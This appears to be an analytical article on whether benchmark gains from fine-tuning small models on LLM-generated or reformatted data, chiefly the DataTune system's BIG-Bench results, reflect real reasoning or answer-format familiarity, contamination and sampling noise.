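# Benchmark gains from LLM-generated training data: reasoning or familiarity with the format?

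## The question and what is needed to follow it

Developers often train a small language model on examples written by a larger one, and the small model's score on a chosen test often rises afterwards. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2024) report a typical case in *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets*. They wanted to improve Mistral-7B, an open-source language model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a set of multiple-choice questions about telling cause from effect. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger model from OpenAI, rewrite rows of public datasets into 3,000 examples in the style of that test. Mistral-7B scored 37.2 before training on these examples and 56.9 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance.

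Training on the 3,000 rows may have made the model better at telling causes from effects. But the score could also have risen without that improvement if the model had become familiar with how such questions look, learned the answer format that the scoring program accepts, or been trained on slightly altered versions of some test questions. Anyone who treats the score as evidence of causal reasoning needs to know which of these happened, though someone who needs a model only for this kind of question may not.

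The question here is what a given batch of training data adds to a given model. Most of the evidence comes from models of about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Whether language models can reason at all is a different question, and a recent result has made it outdated. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The communities that maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Mathlib, its main library, certified that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

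### Benchmarks, models and generated data

A benchmark is a standard test for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines one as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. In its example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives a point if the model's answer matches the correct one. An item is one question with its correct answer. The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of questions that its makers could have written, and a score is evidence of the ability only if success on the sample goes along with success on the rest. Training on examples that imitate the sample can weaken that link. The target benchmark is the one that the examples imitate and on which developers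 report the gain. In the Mistral-7B case, it was one task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that its makers chose to be hard for the language models of the time.

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can be applied to a task in two common ways. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the question, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset and changes its parameters, so the effect lasts for every later question. Gandhi and colleagues included two solved examples with every question, both before and after fine-tuning, so the base model had already been shown what an answer should look like. A 20-point gain is therefore less likely to have come from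 learning the form of the answer alone, though two examples don't always get a model to follow that form.

Fine-tuning needs data, and writing training examples by hand is slow and expensive, so it is appealing to have a language model write them. The model can work from a description of the task alone, which gives fully synthetic data. It can also take a source dataset built for another purpose and rewrite each row in the style of the target benchmark, which gives reformatted data. DataTune, the system behind the Mistral-7B result, uses reformatting. The main attraction of this method is that the source rows supply material the model did not have to invent, but they can also bring test items into the training set.

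### Three things that "format" can mean

Sceptics of such gains tend to say that the model has "only learned the format". "Format" can mean at least three different things, and the claim can be true of one and false of another. Here is one arithmetic item written in two ways.

| | Version with an open answer | Version with options |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question | A baker bakes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls remain? | A baker bakes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls remain? (A) 1 (B) 15 (C) 19 (D) 33 |
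| Question type | Word problem with a free numerical answer | Word problem with four options |
| Solution style | "Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. The baker sells 9 of them, and 24 − 9 = 15." | "4 × 6 − 9 = 15" |
| Answer format | The number 15, inside a box | The letter B, alone on the last line |

The arithmetic is the same in both columns. Everything else differs, and each difference can matter to the score for its own reasons.

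Answer format is the layout of the prompt and the form in which the model must give its answer. It can affect the score because scoring programs often compare text literally. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review use exact matching for at least part of the score, and 21.1% require a specific output format that can itself be hard for a model. A model that works out the rolls correctly but writes "fifteen are left" may get no credit.

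Solution style is how a worked solution is written, including its length, whether it uses sentences or equations, and whether it shows the steps. Question type is the kind of task, whatever its topic. The version with options has a shortcut that the open version lacks. Option D cannot be right, since the baker never had 33 rolls, and a model with enough practice at multiple choice may learn to rule out such options before it calculates. That habit would raise its score on multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, and perhaps in other subjects, without making it better at arithmetic.

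Researchers can vary these layers separately. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of open-ended medical questions, one to give a single answer and the other to give a ranked list, so that only the answer format differed.

Papers use "format" for whichever layer they study, so the large "format effects" reported in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) and *SATQuest* (2025) have little to do with each other. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, "format" means something close to solution style. The experiment used training examples with no worked reasoning, and compared leaving an empty block where the reasoning would go with leaving the block out. After training on chemistry examples without the block, the model Llama-R1-8B stopped producing valid reasoning (0% of responses). With the empty block,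 it still did so in 71% of responses. In *SATQuest*, the formats are different ways of presenting the same logic problem, which can be written in mathematical notation, as a story, or in a machine-readable encoding.

### Four explanations of a gain

Suppose a model's score on the target benchmark has gone up after fine-tuning on generated data. One explanation is that the model could already solve the same questions but lost points by answering in the wrong format, and fine-tuning taught it the right one.

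Alternatively, the model may have become familiar with the question type, learning how such questions work, what a typical wrong option looks like, and how much working to do before answering. If so, giving the base model practice on the same task should shrink the fine-tuned model's lead. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics. Fine-tuned variants led the base model by 27 points on average. Most of that lead disappeared after the base model was aligned to the task with reinforcement learning (training in which the model tries answers and gets a reward for some of them). Models that had learned from a stronger teacher model's solutions were an exception, and seem to have kept a real advantage.

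Test items may also have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination. A semantic duplicate, which is worded differently from a test item but solved by the same reasoning, can be enough to contaminate the data. Reformatted data carry a particular risk because a row in a public source dataset and an item in the target benchmark can come from the same original question. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks.

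Finally, the model may have learned a skill that transfers, meaning it helps on tasks that share neither items nor format with the training data.

Three checks can help decide between these explanations. The first is to test the model on items that have no counterpart in the training data. The second is to see whether the gain carries over to a control benchmark, which is a second test of the same skill in another format. The third is to ask the original questions in a different format.

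| Explanation | Unseen items of the target benchmark | Control benchmark | Same questions in another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format learned | Score rises | No rise | Gain disappears |
| Question type made familiar | Score rises | Little or no rise, unless the question type is similar | Gain survives a new answer format and shrinks with a new question type |
| Test items leaked | No rise | No rise | Gain survives if the model retained the solution, not if it retained only a letter |
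| Transferable skill | Score rises | Score rises | Most of the gain survives |

The evidence papers most often give for a real improvement is a rise on unseen items. Three of the four rows have the same entry in the column for unseen items, so such a rise is evidence only against leakage, and only if the items are unseen in substance as well as in wording.

Results tend to be less clear than these predictions, because a change of format can put either the base model or the fine-tuned one at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to what the training added. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially found that all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model scored below the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 percentage points overall. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the original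 claim. The letter-only prompt did not work for their logic questions, where the base model's score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A tester who switches formats therefore has to check first that the base model can still do the task in the new one.

A gain that disappears in another format does not prove that the model learned no skill, either. The model in *SATQuest* trained on logic problems in mathematical notation and barely improved on equivalent problems in story or machine-readable form. On the machine-readable problems, it wrote long, faulty reasoning in the style it had learned from the mathematical notation. The paper interprets this as reasoning ability tied to one format, which seems fair. Such an ability lies somewhere between familiarity with a question type and a transferable skill, so real cases can fall between the four explanations.

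### More than one cause at a time

Most gains probably have several causes. Sometimes it is possible to subtract one of them. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) scored each response with a strict program and with a lenient one, which also accepts "The answer is A" where the strict program wants the letter in a box. The difference between the two is the accuracy that the model loses to format errors, and the paper then computes

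gain beyond formatting = total gain − (format loss before training − format loss after training).

In an invented example, accuracy rises from 40% to 52%, while the share of responses that are right but in the wrong form falls from 10% to 3%. Better formatting then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, leaving 5. The paper calls the remainder a reasoning gain. This is too generous as a general rule, because the remainder would also include gains from familiarity with the question type and from leaked items.

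Timing can also help separate the causes. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions and recorded how often a program could extract a valid answer from its responses. This rate reached 88.86% by the fifth training step and levelled off at around 95% within 20 steps. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark across many subjects, kept rising well after that. Learning the answer format cannot explain this later rise, since the model had already learned it, but growing familiarity with multiple-choice questions could.

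A third approach is to vary the model that receives the training. *How2Everything* (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B to write how-to instructions, starting from copies saved at different stages of pretraining. The idea is that a partly pretrained model should learn a format about as well as a fully pretrained one, so gains that come mostly from learning the format should be similar at every stage. Instead, the gains from reinforcement learning grew from 3.56 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.33 points at the end. The paper concludes that format is not the main driver, and for reinforcement learning this looks right. But in the same experiment, the gains from ordinary fine-tuning on written examples stayed between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every stage, as one would expect if those examples had taught mostly format.

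## How rows from other datasets are rewritten as benchmark-style examples

Every DataTune example combines text from an existing dataset with new text that a language model wrote, and what a small model can learn from the example depends on which parts came from which source. Gandhi and colleagues designed DataTune for people who have a task but little or no training data for it. The user supplies a short instruction and, if possible, a few solved examples.

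### Finding a source dataset

The search covers the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository that held more than 75,000 datasets at the time. DataFinder, a retrieval model that matches requests in ordinary language to dataset descriptions, picks 25 candidates. GPT-4-Turbo, a larger OpenAI model, then reranks them by selecting one several times, and DataTune keeps the dataset selected most often. GPT-4-Turbo can also reject all the candidates.

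Dataset descriptions often don't give enough information for this choice. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice mathematics task, for which both GSM8K and a dataset called math_qa seem suitable from their descriptions. The columns and a few sample rows show that only math_qa has answer options, which makes it the better source. Gandhi and colleagues report that they therefore also gave GPT-4-Turbo the columns and sample rows, although the reranking prompt in their appendix lists only descriptions and tags.

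The source datasets are the closest ones the search could find, and they can resemble the target in question type as well as topic. Other people built them for other tasks, but some of those tasks are close to the target. Training on rewritten math_qa rows, for example, gives a model practice at both arithmetic and multiple choice.

### From a row to a training example

GPT-4-Turbo also prepares the rewriting. It first expands the user's instruction into a fuller description of the task. It is prompted to "place special focus on the format of the input/output examples" in this step, so the format of the target items is deliberately included from early on. It then sorts the columns of the source dataset into relevant inputs, a relevant output, irrelevant columns and ambiguous ones. Some datasets have no usable output column, so the answer has to come from somewhere else.

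After the task is described and the columns are sorted, GPT-4-Turbo writes a plan, a list of steps for turning one row into one training example. The steps can combine or expand columns, create new ones, or reject the row. GPT-4-Turbo writes one plan per task, and that plan applies to every row.

GPT-3.5-Turbo carries out the plan. For each row, it receives the row, the task description, a sample of the target task and the plan, and it returns an input and an output. Each row needs a separate call, so Gandhi and colleagues used the cheaper model here. If a row doesn't suit the task, GPT-3.5-Turbo returns nothing and DataTune discards the row. If too few rows remain, DataTune moves to the next dataset in the ranking, using up to four datasets to reach 3,000 examples. If a large share of a dataset's rows fail, DataTune drops the whole dataset.

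The paper's own example is a BIG-Bench task in which the model must pick the right English description of a piece of Python code. DataTune found a dataset of programming questions with solutions and test cases. Suppose one row contains the question "Read a list of whole numbers and print the sum of the even ones", a two-line solution and some tests. (The plan is the published one; the row is invented.) Following the plan, GPT-3.5-Turbo takes the code from the "solutions" column and works out what it does. It writes one correct description and several plausible wrong ones, adds the labels that the target items use, and gives the correct description as the output. The finished input could look like this:

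```
Python code:
nums = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
print(sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0))
choice: prints how many numbers are even
choice: prints the sum of the even numbers
choice: prints the largest even number
choice: prints the sum of all the numbers
```

The output is "prints the sum of the even numbers".

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Python code | The source row, unchanged |
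| The labels "Python code:" and "choice:", and the order of the parts | The example items of the target benchmark |
| Correct description | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Wrong descriptions | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Decision about which description is correct | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Programming question and test cases | Nowhere: the plan leaves them out |

The programming question states what the code is supposed to do, so it was the closest thing in the row to a ready-made label, but the plan doesn't use it. Instead, the label is GPT-3.5-Turbo's interpretation of the code. A small model trained on 3,000 such labels may pick up some of the larger model's knowledge of Python along with the layout. It may also pick up patterns in how GPT-3.5-Turbo writes. If the correct description tends to be more carefully worded than the wrong ones, the small model can learn to choose it by its wording, without using the code.

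How much the language model invents depends on the source. A math_qa row already has options and an answer, so rewriting it may involve little more than a new layout. In the Python example, everything except the code and the labels is new. Both cases are called "reformatted data", although the Python example involves much more than a change of format.

### Checks on the data

Gandhi and colleagues compared their reformatted data with fully synthetic data in four ways, one of which was counting near-duplicates. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of one text's wording recurs in the same order in another. An example counted as a near-duplicate if its overlap with any other example in the same dataset reached a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the task. On three of five tasks, more than half of the fully synthetic examples were near-duplicates, but almost none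 of the reformatted examples were.

They also counted unique bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) per example:

| Task | Benchmark's own items | Fully synthetic data | Reformatted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Python code | 13.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Elementary mathematics | 10.8 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| Implicatures (does an indirect reply mean yes or no?) | 9.9 | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| Temporal sequences (when could an event have happened?) | 1.0 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
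| Medical questions in Russian | 62.0 | 20.8 | 11.6 |

This comparison omits the cause-and-effect task, which showed the large gain described earlier. The two identical figures for fully synthetic data look like a copying error, so the last two rows may be unreliable. Reformatting does clearly better in the first three rows, though length explains part of its advantage on the Python task, where the reformatted inputs are more than two and a half times as long as the benchmark's own. Temporal sequences show why variety is an awkward goal. The real items are extremely repetitive, so if the 20.8 is right, the fully synthetic examples were far more varied than the test they were meant to imitate.

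GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the difficulty of examples from four tasks on a scale of 1 to 5, without giving reasons. It rated the reformatted examples harder than the fully synthetic ones on every task except the Russian one. But the ratings reflect how hard an example looks, so a long program can get a high rating even if three of its four descriptions are obviously wrong.

Finally, Gandhi and colleagues checked the labels of 300 examples of each kind by hand, for the Python task only, and found 88% correct in the reformatted data and 86.6% in the fully synthetic data. The difference is about four examples, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The result still supports their modest conclusion that the greater variety and difficulty didn't reduce accuracy. At an accuracy of 88%, about 360 of the 3,000 reformatted examples for this task probably have a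 wrong answer.

All four checks describe the examples before any model has trained on them, so none of them measures reasoning. A varied, difficult and correctly labelled dataset can still contain a shortcut, such as the correct option usually being the longest. The duplicate counts compare training examples only with each other, so they can't show whether test items leaked into the training data.

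### How one plan spoiled a whole dataset

The Russian task consists of yes-or-no questions about medical texts in Russian. DataTune found a Russian source dataset, and GPT-4-Turbo planned to translate it into English, where question-and-answer pairs would be easier to write. The plan left out the step of translating the finished pairs back into Russian. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed it for each row and produced English training examples for a Russian test. Gandhi and colleagues describe the data as close in concept but far from correct in practice.

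They attribute the system's trouble with other languages mainly to GPT-3.5's largely English training, but the mistake here was in GPT-4-Turbo's plan. A leading model of late 2026 would probably not omit the step, but the design would still let a single error in a plan affect every example, because no later step compares the examples with the target items. Mistral-7B's score on the Russian test still rose after this training, which is hard to explain by practice at reading Russian.

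### Rows without rewriting, and writing without rows

DataTune grew out of *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which keeps retrieved rows as they are. The user picks a dataset from a list of 25 and marks the input and output columns. The system then puts the user's instruction in front of each row and mixes the rows with fully synthetic examples from GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one batch of 200 generated questions, 120 were duplicates, and the number fell to 25 when each prompt included a random sample of earlier examples.

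One of their experiments directly concerns form and content. The target was SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, and the researchers excluded SQuAD itself from the search. The nearest remaining dataset was the Children's Book Test, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage from a children's book. The figures are percentages of answers that match exactly.

| Training data | Examples | Score on SQuAD |
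|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | 3,000 | 56.79 |
| Fully synthetic | 3,000 | 44.20 |
| Both together | 6,000 | 61.46 |
| SQuAD's own training data | 3,000 | 61.64 |

In an experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, training on rows from a neighbouring task, left in their original format, worked better than training on examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote to match the target task. Gandhi and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that existing data alone do worse than synthetic data, but the results show the opposite. The advantage of combining the two is less certain, because the combined set was also twice as large. The trained model was small even for this literature, at 250 million parameters. Viswanathan and colleagues tested three tasks in all, training a separate model for each and testing it only on that task.

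At the other extreme, a system can use no source rows at all. In *TarGEN*, Gupta, Scaria and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to recreate eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, from descriptions of the tasks. ChatGPT first lists settings, such as a book review or geopolitical news, to keep the examples varied. For most tasks it then writes a "seed" for each example, such as a passage or a pair of nouns. The next prompt specifies a label, and ChatGPT writes an example to fit it. For COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, ChatGPT writes a premise, one option that has the required causal relation to it and one that doesn't. The correct option alternates between first and second place, so a model can't score well by favouring one position.

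DataTune's plan for the Python task works in the opposite order, starting with the code and deriving the label from it. Choosing the label first lets researchers control the balance of answers, but the text may not match the label. Gupta and colleagues therefore have ChatGPT review every example and correct wrong labels, which raised the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model by 5.9% on average.

On the original SuperGLUE test items, models trained on the recreated data scored about 1 to 3 points higher than models trained on the real training data. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their data and tested it on six other benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K. It averaged 49.20 across the six, compared with 46.58 when trained instead on Self-Instruct, a general set of synthetic instructions. Their data worked better than Self-Instruct on these benchmarks,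 but without a score for Llama 2 before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether either dataset improved the model.

### Row rewriting in 2026

Later systems leave more of the work to the language model, including the choice of method. In *DataChef*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program that turns a pool of datasets into training data for a given benchmark. One such program, for the climate benchmark ClimaQA, takes open questions and answers about earth science from the Stack Exchange forums and has a language model convert them into questions with four options, making up wrong answers that sound scientific. It also selects climate-related items from ScienceQA, whose questions already have options, and changes only their layout. The program puts the answer letters in lower case for the Stack Exchange questions but leaves them in capitals for the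 ScienceQA ones, so the small model apparently trains on a mixture of "b" and "B".

DataChef learned to write such programs through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a separate language model's grades for a sample of the finished examples. An example gets 0 if it breaks the required output format or has a wrong answer, 0.4 if it is correct and well-formed but irrelevant to the task, and 1 if it passes every check. The reward therefore penalizes a format error more than irrelevance. Chen and colleagues also compared these grades with the scores of models trained on the data, which DataTune's checks did not do. The correlation averaged 0.59 over six benchmarks, so the grades predict scores to some extent. But those are scores on the target benchmark, which a good match in format can raise by itself.

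In the best-known result from this work, training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 20.0 to 66.7 on AIME 2025, a test from a mathematics competition for school students. To get that result, a human expert picked the most promising of 32 programs, partly by how well the format of their data matched the benchmark. A program picked at random from those that ran gave a score of 30.0. Chen and colleagues describe their test benchmarks as held-out, and three of them as out-of-domain. Both terms are relative to what DataChef had encountered while learning to write programs. Each small model was trained for one benchmark and tested only on that one, so the results give no evidence about whether the gains transfer to other benchmarks.

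Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, let a language model search for the best combination of datasets, rewriting methods and training settings. The source datasets again closely resemble the target benchmarks. For AIME 2025, the search started from AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, it started from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. One prompt turns a source row into a new question, and a separate prompt produces the answer without access to the original answer. This avoids attaching an old answer to a changed question, but it also discards the original answer completely.

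In one of their runs, most of the improvement came before any rewriting, which suggests that the rewriting itself may add little. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 7.9 on HumanEval before training and 52.4 after the first attempt, which used no rewritten rows. Rewritten rows raised the best score to 55.5, and examples that corrected the model's own mistakes on a separate dataset raised it to 62.2. The attempts may have differed in other settings too, so these scores are only a rough guide to the effect of each change.

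Liu and colleagues tested their models only on the benchmarks they were training for, and they had already used up to half of each benchmark's items to guide the search. Their runs with six targets at once offer limited evidence of how gains spread. In one of them, better results on school arithmetic did not bring comparable gains on science, even though the training included science questions. The selected model went from 12.7 to 76.7 on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, but only from 14.1 to 16.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where guessing would score 25. Some of the other combinations in that run did well on GSM8K but made GPQA scores substantially worse.

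Starting scores below chance, like that 14.1, arise under testing rules that Liu and colleagues took from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Under these rules, AI agents have ten hours to train a small base model for a single benchmark, using data they find or make themselves, and are judged only by the score on that benchmark. The base models do so badly at first partly because they fail to follow the required format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few solved examples and dropped the chat markup around the prompt, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training. The best agent reached 23.2, so a better prompt could have achieved about two-thirds of its apparent gain. The exception was a benchmark of function calls, in which the model must produce a correctly structured command for another program. Solved examples barely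 helped there (1.7, against 1.5 without them), while training by the best agent raised the score to 75.9.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to convert existing data without a language model. It targets Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models work by typing commands into a computer. A fixed template puts existing math, coding and software engineering problems into the benchmark's prompt and adds a suffix that depends on the kind of problem. The problems stay the same, so comparing models trained on the wrapped and unwrapped versions would isolate the effect of the prompt's layout. DataTune's examples don't allow that effect to be isolated as cleanly, because GPT-3.5-Turbo often changes the layout, the question and the answer in the same step.

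## What the reported gains on six BIG-Bench tasks show

Gandhi and colleagues measured DataTune's effect on six BIG-Bench tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on data that imitated the task, then tested that copy only on the same task. The results therefore can't show whether the gains carry over to other tests, but they can still make some explanations of the gains more likely than others. They also show that some of the gains are too small to need explaining.

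### BIG-Bench and its normalized score

BIG-Bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, appeared in 2022. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions created its 204 tasks. The best models of the time averaged less than 20 on a scale where experts should score close to 100. GPT-4 soon did about as well as people, or better, on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the most difficult ones.

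Raw accuracy is hard to compare across such tasks, because 50% is what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question but a fairly good result on a hard question with five options. BIG-Bench therefore rescales it:

normalized score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (top − chance)

Here "chance" is the accuracy expected from guessing, and "top" is the reference top performance, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as a human expert's. The conversions below set "top" at 100% accuracy, as the code in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* does for other benchmarks. A negative score means the model did worse than guessing.

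The cause-and-effect task has two options per item, so chance accuracy is 50%. Mistral-7B's score of 37.2 before training corresponds to an accuracy of 50 + 0.372 × 50 = 68.6%, and its 56.9 after DataTune corresponds to 78.4%. The gain of about 20 points in score is thus about 10 percentage points in accuracy. The temporal sequences task has four options, so a score of −2.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 25 − 0.025 × 75 = 23.1%.

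### The experiment and its results

Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, a memory-saving method that compresses the model's original parameters, leaves them fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training made three passes through the examples. They did four training runs with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a measure of error on examples held back from training.

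They compared DataTune with four other sources of training data: existing data found by the dataset search and left unchanged, fully synthetic data, the mix of those two used by the earlier system Prompt2Model, and a mix of DataTune's examples with fully synthetic ones. Every row of the table except the last is for Mistral-7B.

| Training data | Examples | Cause and effect | Russian medical | Python descriptions | Implicatures | Temporal sequences | Elementary math | Average |
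|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (few-shot prompting) | 0 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 39.0 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 29.8 |
| Existing data, not rewritten | 3,000 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 62.3 | 39.9 | −4.7 | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| Fully synthetic | 3,000 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 60.8 | 41.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| DataTune | 3,000 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 41.9 | −2.1 | 1.3 | 36.2 |
| Prompt2Model | 6,000 | 33.8 | 86.0 | 73.4 | 44.0 | −2.0 | 4.7 | 40.0 |
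| DataTune and fully synthetic | 6,000 | 41.2 | 68.0 | 84.5 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 8.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, untrained | 0 | 96.7 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 64.2 | 50.6 | 30.4 | 68.0 |

DataTune alone raised the average score by 6.4 points over few-shot prompting and by 2.9 points over fully synthetic data. The 2.9-point lead depends on the cause and effect task. Without that task, fully synthetic data average slightly higher, at 32.5 against 32.1 for DataTune.

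### Where the 49% and 34% come from

According to the abstract, DataTune improves on few-shot prompting by 49% and on existing methods that use synthetic or retrieved data by 34%. The abstract of the version that Gandhi and colleagues published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024 gives the same figures. Both are relative gains for the combined dataset of 6,000 examples, whose score of 44.5 is 49% higher than the 29.8 for few-shot prompting and 34% higher than the 33.3 for existing methods. With only DataTune's own 3,000 examples, the gains are 21% and 9%.

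The 34% figure also compares 6,000 examples with 3,000. Prompt2Model is a fairer comparison because it also used 6,000, and the combined dataset beats it by 4.5 points, or 11%. The text of the preprint gives this lead as 8.3 points, which is the combined dataset's lead over DataTune alone (44.5 − 36.2), so someone probably subtracted the wrong row. The introduction understates the gains over few-shot prompting, giving 5.2 points for DataTune and 8 for the combined dataset, where the table gives 6.4 and 14.7.

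Relative gains also look larger in normalized score than in accuracy, because the normalized score measures only performance above chance. On the cause and effect task, DataTune's relative gain is 53% in normalized score but 14% in accuracy.

### How many items the gains amount to

The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists the number of items for all of the six tasks except the Russian one. From those numbers, one can estimate how many items Mistral-7B answered correctly.

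| Task | Items | Options assumed | Correct before training | Correct after DataTune | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python descriptions | 60 | 4 | 43 | 47 | +4 |
| Cause and effect | 153 | 2 | 105 | 120 | +15 |
| Implicatures | 492 | 2 | 342 | 349 | +7 |
| Temporal sequences | 1,000 | 4 | 231 | 234 | +3 |
| Elementary math | 38,160 | 5 | about 8,520 | about 8,030 | about −490 |

These counts assume that the tests used every listed item. For the three smallest tasks, the published scores correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of items, which supports the assumed numbers of options.

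A gain of 8.9 points on the Python task sounds substantial, but it comes from four items. The standard error gives an idea of how much a score would vary if the makers of the test had happened to write a different set of similar items. For a normalized score, with accuracy *p* and chance *c* written as fractions and *n* items, it is

standard error = 100 / (1 − *c*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

On the Python task, the standard error of the score is 7.8 points before training and 7.1 after. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gain would be √(7.8² + 7.1²), or about 10.5 points, which is more than the gain. For cause and effect, the same calculation gives standard errors of 7.5 and 6.7 points for the scores and about 10 for the gain. The gain of 19.7 points is therefore borderline, at about two standard errors.

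Both models answered the same items, so their scores are not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably smaller than if they were. An item-by-item comparison would settle this, but the published scores are only totals. Even in the most favourable case, where the trained model gained four items and lost none, the Python result is weak evidence of a real improvement. If each changed item were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

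The cause-and-effect result may be weaker than it appears because the test may have used only 51 separate questions, not 153. Out of 153, Mistral-7B's scores of 37.2, 41.2, 52.9 and 56.9 correspond to 105, 108, 117 and 120 correct answers. All four counts are multiples of three, which would be an odd coincidence with 153 separate questions but is what we would expect with 51. Prompt2Model's score of 33.8 doesn't fit either total. With 51 questions, DataTune's gain would be five questions, and its standard error would be about 17 points.

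BIG-Bench Hard excludes tasks as small as the Python task. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, the benchmark includes only tasks with at least 103 examples, so that at least 100 remain for testing after three are used as demonstrations.

Averaging over tasks reduces the uncertainty a little. Across the five tasks with known sizes, DataTune's mean gain is 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. The combined dataset's mean gain is 12.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which could add to the uncertainty.

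### Which tasks improved

With DataTune alone, the clear gains are in cause and effect (19.7 points), Python descriptions (8.9) and Russian medical questions (8.2). Cause and effect accounts for half of the average gain. Temporal sequences stayed at chance, and elementary math fell from 2.9 to 1.3. If the math test used all 38,160 items, that fall is too large to be sampling error, although it is only slightly more than one percentage point of accuracy.

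The two tasks that did not improve are the ones that most clearly need several steps. In temporal sequences, the model must work out when an event could have happened from where a person was at other times, and the math items need a calculation. A cause-and-effect item, like many of the others, can be answered with a single judgement. The target items require only an answer, so training on imitations of them gives a model no practice at writing out intermediate steps. Before training, Mistral-7B was well above chance on every task that improved noticeably and close to chance on the two that did not. The training may have improved judgements the model could already make but not taught it to work through a problem.

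Six tasks are far too few to prove this. They differ in source dataset, subject, language, number of options and number of steps, and any of these differences could explain which ones improved. The results with the combined dataset are also evidence against a simple version of the idea. Training on it raised accuracy from 23.1% to 37.7% on temporal sequences and from 22.3% to 26.5% on elementary math. These scores are still low, but the tests are large, and the two gains have the strongest statistical support in the table. So training on generated examples did help with multi-step tasks once there were more examples or more kinds of them.

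It isn't clear which of the two mattered. Gandhi and colleagues argue that DataTune's examples and fully synthetic ones cover different parts of a task. To support this, they converted the math questions into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted these in two dimensions. The two kinds of question formed largely separate clusters, which makes the idea plausible but shows only that the questions differ. The combined dataset was also twice as large as either part, and no condition used 6,000 examples of one kind.

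### How much the answer format can explain

Every prompt, before and after training, included two solved examples, which limits how much Mistral-7B could gain by learning the answer format. The scoring may limit this gain further. Gandhi and colleagues report BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade, which BIG-Bench's standard program computes by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. If they scored Mistral-7B this way, it could not lose points for writing a correct answer in the wrong form, though the format could still affect which option it assigns the highest probability.

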